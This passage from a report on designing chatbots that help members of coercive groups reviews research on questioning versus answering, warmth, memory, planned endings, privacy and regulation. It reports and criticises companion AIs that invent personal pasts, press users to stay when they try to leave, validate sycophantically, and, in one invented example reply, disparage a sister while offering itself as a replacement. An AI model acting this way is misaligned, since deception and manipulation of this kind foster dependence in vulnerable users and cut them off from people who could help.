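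Signing a petition is very different from leaving a group, but if the same pattern holds, a chatbot that sticks to evidence might convince a member that her leader lied without making her any more likely to phone her sister. Emotional pressure would be a poor remedy because it would repeat what the group does. Practical help with the phone call is more promising, though nobody has compared the two.

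### Asking or telling?

Questions seem more respectful than answers because they leave the thinking to the other person. Rani and colleagues worried that persuasive AI weakens people's judgement, so they suggest chatbots that teach through Socratic questioning.

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of advice. The 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice. One style stated the key fact, another reasoned step by step, and another asked a question. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the questioning adviser asked how Nike and ASICS were connected, which gave anyone who didn't know the answer a second question to work out.

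Direct answers and step-by-step explanations clearly improved accuracy, but questions did not. People spent about 18 seconds longer on a claim when the adviser asked a question than when it gave the answer. Confidence rose after every style of advice, so questions made people more confident but not more accurate. Several participants complained about being asked questions, though questions ranked about level with direct answers overall.

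The experiment tested each style on its own set of only five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. The adviser also asked one fixed question and, unlike a teacher, couldn't follow it up.

School research is more favourable to chatbots that ask questions. *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) studied students solving science problems. Students using a general-purpose chatbot often told it to translate, format or just give the answer. A chatbot that asked questions led students to reason, summarise and explain. But these students were learning a method, while the fact-checkers wanted to know whether a claim was true.

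The two results suggest that a chatbot should answer when it has information the member lacks, such as whether the leader has a criminal conviction. It should ask when she is better informed, for example about what the group promised her or whom she trusts. But in Langone's account of recruitment, leaders use skilful questioning to find a recruit's weaknesses, so a chatbot that asks about a member's fears should explain why it is asking.

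Another idea is to slow people down. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes six designs meant to keep users thinking about a task instead of just accepting what the AI writes. The designers dropped earlier attempts, such as shaking text and random capital letters, because these only made the answers hard to read. The designs address reliance on AI for tasks, and someone who wants comfort at night may need a different kind of interruption, or none.

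### How warm should it be?

The best trial of a feature that affects emotional dependence varied how hard an AI tried to form a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of an open model to produce five versions. The warmer ones joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The colder ones were formal and kept their distance. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

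| Rating out of 100 | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions produced more attachment but no detectable improvement in emotional or social health after a month. They lifted people's mood for a while after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more grew sadder at each parting while liking the AI less. This is the sort of change one would expect early in dependence, though it isn't a diagnosis.

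A cold chatbot could be the wrong design for a frightened person. In the first conversation, the warmer versions scored 11 points higher for being engaging, and by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to four. The disadvantage of a cooler manner is therefore greatest in the first conversation, when a frightened person is deciding whether they will stay or leave. The trial can't show how many people would have left, because its participants had agreed to come back every weekday. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions.

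Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the most effusive version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to that peak. An ordinary chatbot may therefore need its warmth reduced before anyone uses it to help loosen coercive group ties.

A designer could separate the different things that "warmth" covers, such as acknowledging that a person is afraid and pretending to have a life. A man in Chen and Hiniker's study told his AI companion about relatives who didn't understand his autism, and it claimed that its own family had hated it for being autistic. He found this comforting and thought the app was worth $40. A mentor at Exit Sweden can offer the same comfort honestly because he was once in the movement himself. A chatbot that invents a shared past gains trust by deceiving the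 person it is supposed to help.

Kirk and colleagues varied all these behaviours together, so their trial can't show which of them causes attachment. In the ISD test, ChatGPT often acknowledged the user's feelings without giving any high-risk replies, which suggests that a chatbot can be sympathetic without the other behaviours. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), on a chatbot that coaches people to exercise, similarly recommends balancing warmth with a clear signal that the chatbot is a tool and not a friend, even though seeing it as human could make users feel cared for and motivate them.

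A chatbot's tendency to agree with users may also matter. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults how 15 aspects of chatbot design affected their use. Only their answers about how the chatbot validated their thoughts and feelings differed clearly with how dependent they said they were. One result out of 15 could be chance, and dependent people may notice validation more, but the finding fits the earlier evidence on sycophancy.

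### What should it remember?

Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether the AI could draw on a person's earlier chats, and found that this had little effect on how attached people became or how well they felt. People did notice the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Access also made the AI seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious.

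Some users would disagree. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said her Replika grew more endearing as it learned about her, until it became "more than a tool". She may be right about herself, since a month of short chats is a weak test of what happens when someone confides in a companion for longer. But people are poor judges of what makes them attached. Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions seemed much more personalised even to people whose AI had no memory.

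If the trial's findings hold, it makes sense to remove the AI's persona before its memory. Removing the invented feelings and invented life should reduce attachment while leaving the AI almost as helpful. Wiping its memory would reduce attachment only a little and force a frightened person to explain her situation again every time.

For a member of a coercive group, the stronger argument against chatbot memory is that somebody else might read what is stored. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion chatbot remembers. A member could then keep the address of a refuge and delete what she had said about her doubts.

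### Ending well

Support from an AI is always available, unlike support from friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that because of this, each comforting conversation with an AI makes the next more likely. It reports that a month of ordinary conversation changed where people preferred to look for support, even though nobody had told the AI to act as an emotional supporter. Removing a supportive persona therefore won't entirely remove the pull toward relying on the AI.

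A planned end might help separate help from control. The chatbot could agree at the start to a handful of conversations about a particular problem, space out the later ones, and use the last to hand the user over to a person. No trial has tested this, but some evidence suggests it would have to deal with sadness at parting, which rose most in the final week of Kirk and colleagues' trial, when people were about to lose daily access. Like the exit programmes that stay in occasional touch with former clients, a chatbot could let people return with a new problem, as long as it didn't send messages to bring them back.

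Ending a single conversation well is much easier. The replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, which pressed users to stay, gained so little time that a company would lose almost nothing by dropping them. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every message with a question. One of their participants decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later, it said it had missed her.

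A referral gives the user somewhere to go when a chatbot's planned involvement ends. Existing referral schemes have not yet shown that people follow up, but a chatbot can also do some of the connecting itself. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that guides pairs of loved ones through shared memories, so its success depends on the two people talking to each other. Participants felt uneasy with it at first but relaxed as they went on, and some thought a third party could calm people down before a talk turned into a scolding. These pairs were on good enough terms to sit down together, but a group member and her estranged sister may not be.

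Timing a referral is difficult. In the chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, fewer than one in ten user messages showed any sign of overreliance, and many of those signs were harmless. They propose responses that become firmer as signs recur and combine, so that one lonely evening doesn't set off a warning. This requires software to keep reading the conversations, which raises the problem of data.

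### Who can read it, and who pays?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information with the chatbot averaged 68 out of 100, far above the other measures of attachment, and was slightly higher with the warmer versions. Leaders of coercive groups can use confessions against anyone who leaves, and a chat history containing similar disclosures could be used the same way.

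Most privacy advice is about protecting users from the company. Namvarpour and colleagues want users to be able to take their data elsewhere, because losing years of conversation is a reason to stay with an app. A member of a coercive group also has to worry about the person who pays her phone bill. For her, a downloaded archive could be dangerous, and a chat that leaves no trace on the device would be much more useful, although a counsellor who later takes over would have nothing to read.

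The evidence on business models rests on one app, Flourish, the only one in the goodbye audit that neither sold premium extras nor pressed users to stay. Flourish was also the app most focused on wellness, so its purpose, rather than its business model, may explain the lack of pressure. Kirk and colleagues suggest that commercial training can favour attachment without any bad intent, because it usually relies on people's preferences in single conversations, when a relationship-seeking AI is most appealing.

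A flat fee or public funding would weaken the incentive to keep people talking. The exit counsellors' code forbids payment for each successful referral, because a helper who earns money by sending people somewhere has a reason to send them. A government funder would also have its own purposes, so the chatbot should tell users who pays for it, whatever the source.

### An invented example: the leader and the sister

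Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot late at night. The leader of her group has forbidden her to contact her sister, and she doesn't know what to do. Both replies below are invented.

The first chatbot says it is heartbroken for her. It tells her that her sister probably never understood her, that it understands her, and that nobody can forbid her to talk to it. It asks her to come back every night and tell it everything. This might well help her through the night, and she might rate it highly. But the chatbot has criticized her sister without evidence and offered itself as a replacement, and it hasn't asked whether anyone else can see her phone. She still isn't speaking to her sister, so on the one practical question the chatbot has helped the leader.

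The second chatbot says that this sounds painful, and that it is an AI which can help her think it through but won't decide for her. Over the next few messages, it does the following:

1. It asks whether anyone else can see the phone or the account, and explains how to delete the chat.
2. It asks whether she is safe tonight, and what would happen if the group found out that she had been in touch with her sister. If someone is threatening her, it gives her an emergency number.
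3. It tells her that former members of coercive groups often describe rules like this one, but that a single rule doesn't settle what kind of group she is in. It suggests considering what reason the leader gave and how he reacts to questions.
4. It asks what she wants, and whether her sister has ever frightened or hurt her, since people sometimes have good reasons to avoid a relative.
5. If she wants contact, it helps her write two lines to her sister, or to somebody else she trusts, and work out a safe way to send them. It also names a support organisation for members and their families.
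6. When she says she has to go, it wishes her well and leaves it there.

The second reply guides her towards other people, and the chatbot should admit this if she asks, but it leaves her free to do nothing. Its weakness is that six steps, however sensible, can feel like a form, and someone who is crying may not want to discuss account settings. The safety question still has to come early, because someone else may be able to see everything she types before it. A good human helper would judge the pace from her voice, which a text chatbot can't hear.

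Nobody has tested either reply on a member of a coercive group. The first would probably do better on the measures companies collect most easily, such as the rating she gives it and whether she returns the next day.

### What the rules require in December 2026

California and New York were among the first American states with laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) is the text of California's law, SB 243. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools* (2026) compares the American laws with China's much broader rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. In the European Union, the most relevant rules are two articles of the AI Act.

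| Rule | What it requires for everyone | Extra protection for minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | A notice that the companion is an AI, if a reasonable person might think it human; a protocol on suicide and self-harm, with referral to crisis services | Notice in every case; a reminder to take a break every three hours; limits on sexual content |
| New York, S3008C | Detection of suicidal thoughts, referral to crisis services, and reminders that the user is talking to a computer | |
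| China, rules on humanlike AI | No design that induces emotional dependence or replaces real relationships; no emotional manipulation against users' interests; a break reminder after two hours; help in a crisis | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent under 14 for other humanlike services |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Also bans exploiting vulnerability due to age |
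| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Users must learn that they are dealing with an AI | |

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits. The final law omits both provisions but lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

China is the only one of these governments that aims to prevent dependence itself in users of any age. Xinhua (2026) adds that platforms must give users full control over their personal data. Larger services also need a safety assessment, although Just Security points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

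The first effect of the Chinese rules was that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built, about ten days after announcing it. Some people had modelled theirs on a dead parent or partner, and mourned a second time. Doubao's owner kept its customers by directing them to another of its apps, which specialises in personas, but didn't help them find human company. A rule against dependence needs to specify how a service should withdraw from people who already depend on it.

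Developers have policies of their own. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that the model can give emotional support while also caring whether the person has other sources of it. These are sensible aims, but the companies can change them at any time and users can't enforce them.

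Some safeguards could backfire for users in coercive groups. According to Just Security, OpenAI may notify a linked parent when a teenager is in acute distress, and Chinese providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis. That is right for most families, but if the parents belong to the group, or the emergency contact is its leader, the alert goes to the people the user is afraid of. A provider could reduce this risk by letting users name somebody else in advance.

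None of the rules in the table specifically requires a chatbot to tell an adult that it is trying to change their mind. The EU does require political advertisements to name their sponsor, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending that logic to persuasive chatbots. The rules also don't require a planned end, limit what a companion for adults may remember, or stop a company from earning more the longer people stay. They require referrals only for crises such as suicidal thoughts, which leaves out a woman whose leader has cut her off from her sister but who isn't in immediate danger.

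Messages that pressure users to stay when they try to leave are a partial exception. China's ban on manipulation may cover the worst of them, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that a December 2025 draft required an easy exit. Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only where significant harm is likely, and an extra minute of chat is unlikely to cause that. From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will restrict messages in which a companion acts abandoned, but only when the user is a minor. General consumer law can cover some of the remaining cases. Chen and Hiniker cite an American order against the dating company Match Group, which had used notifications about supposed admirers to sell subscriptions.
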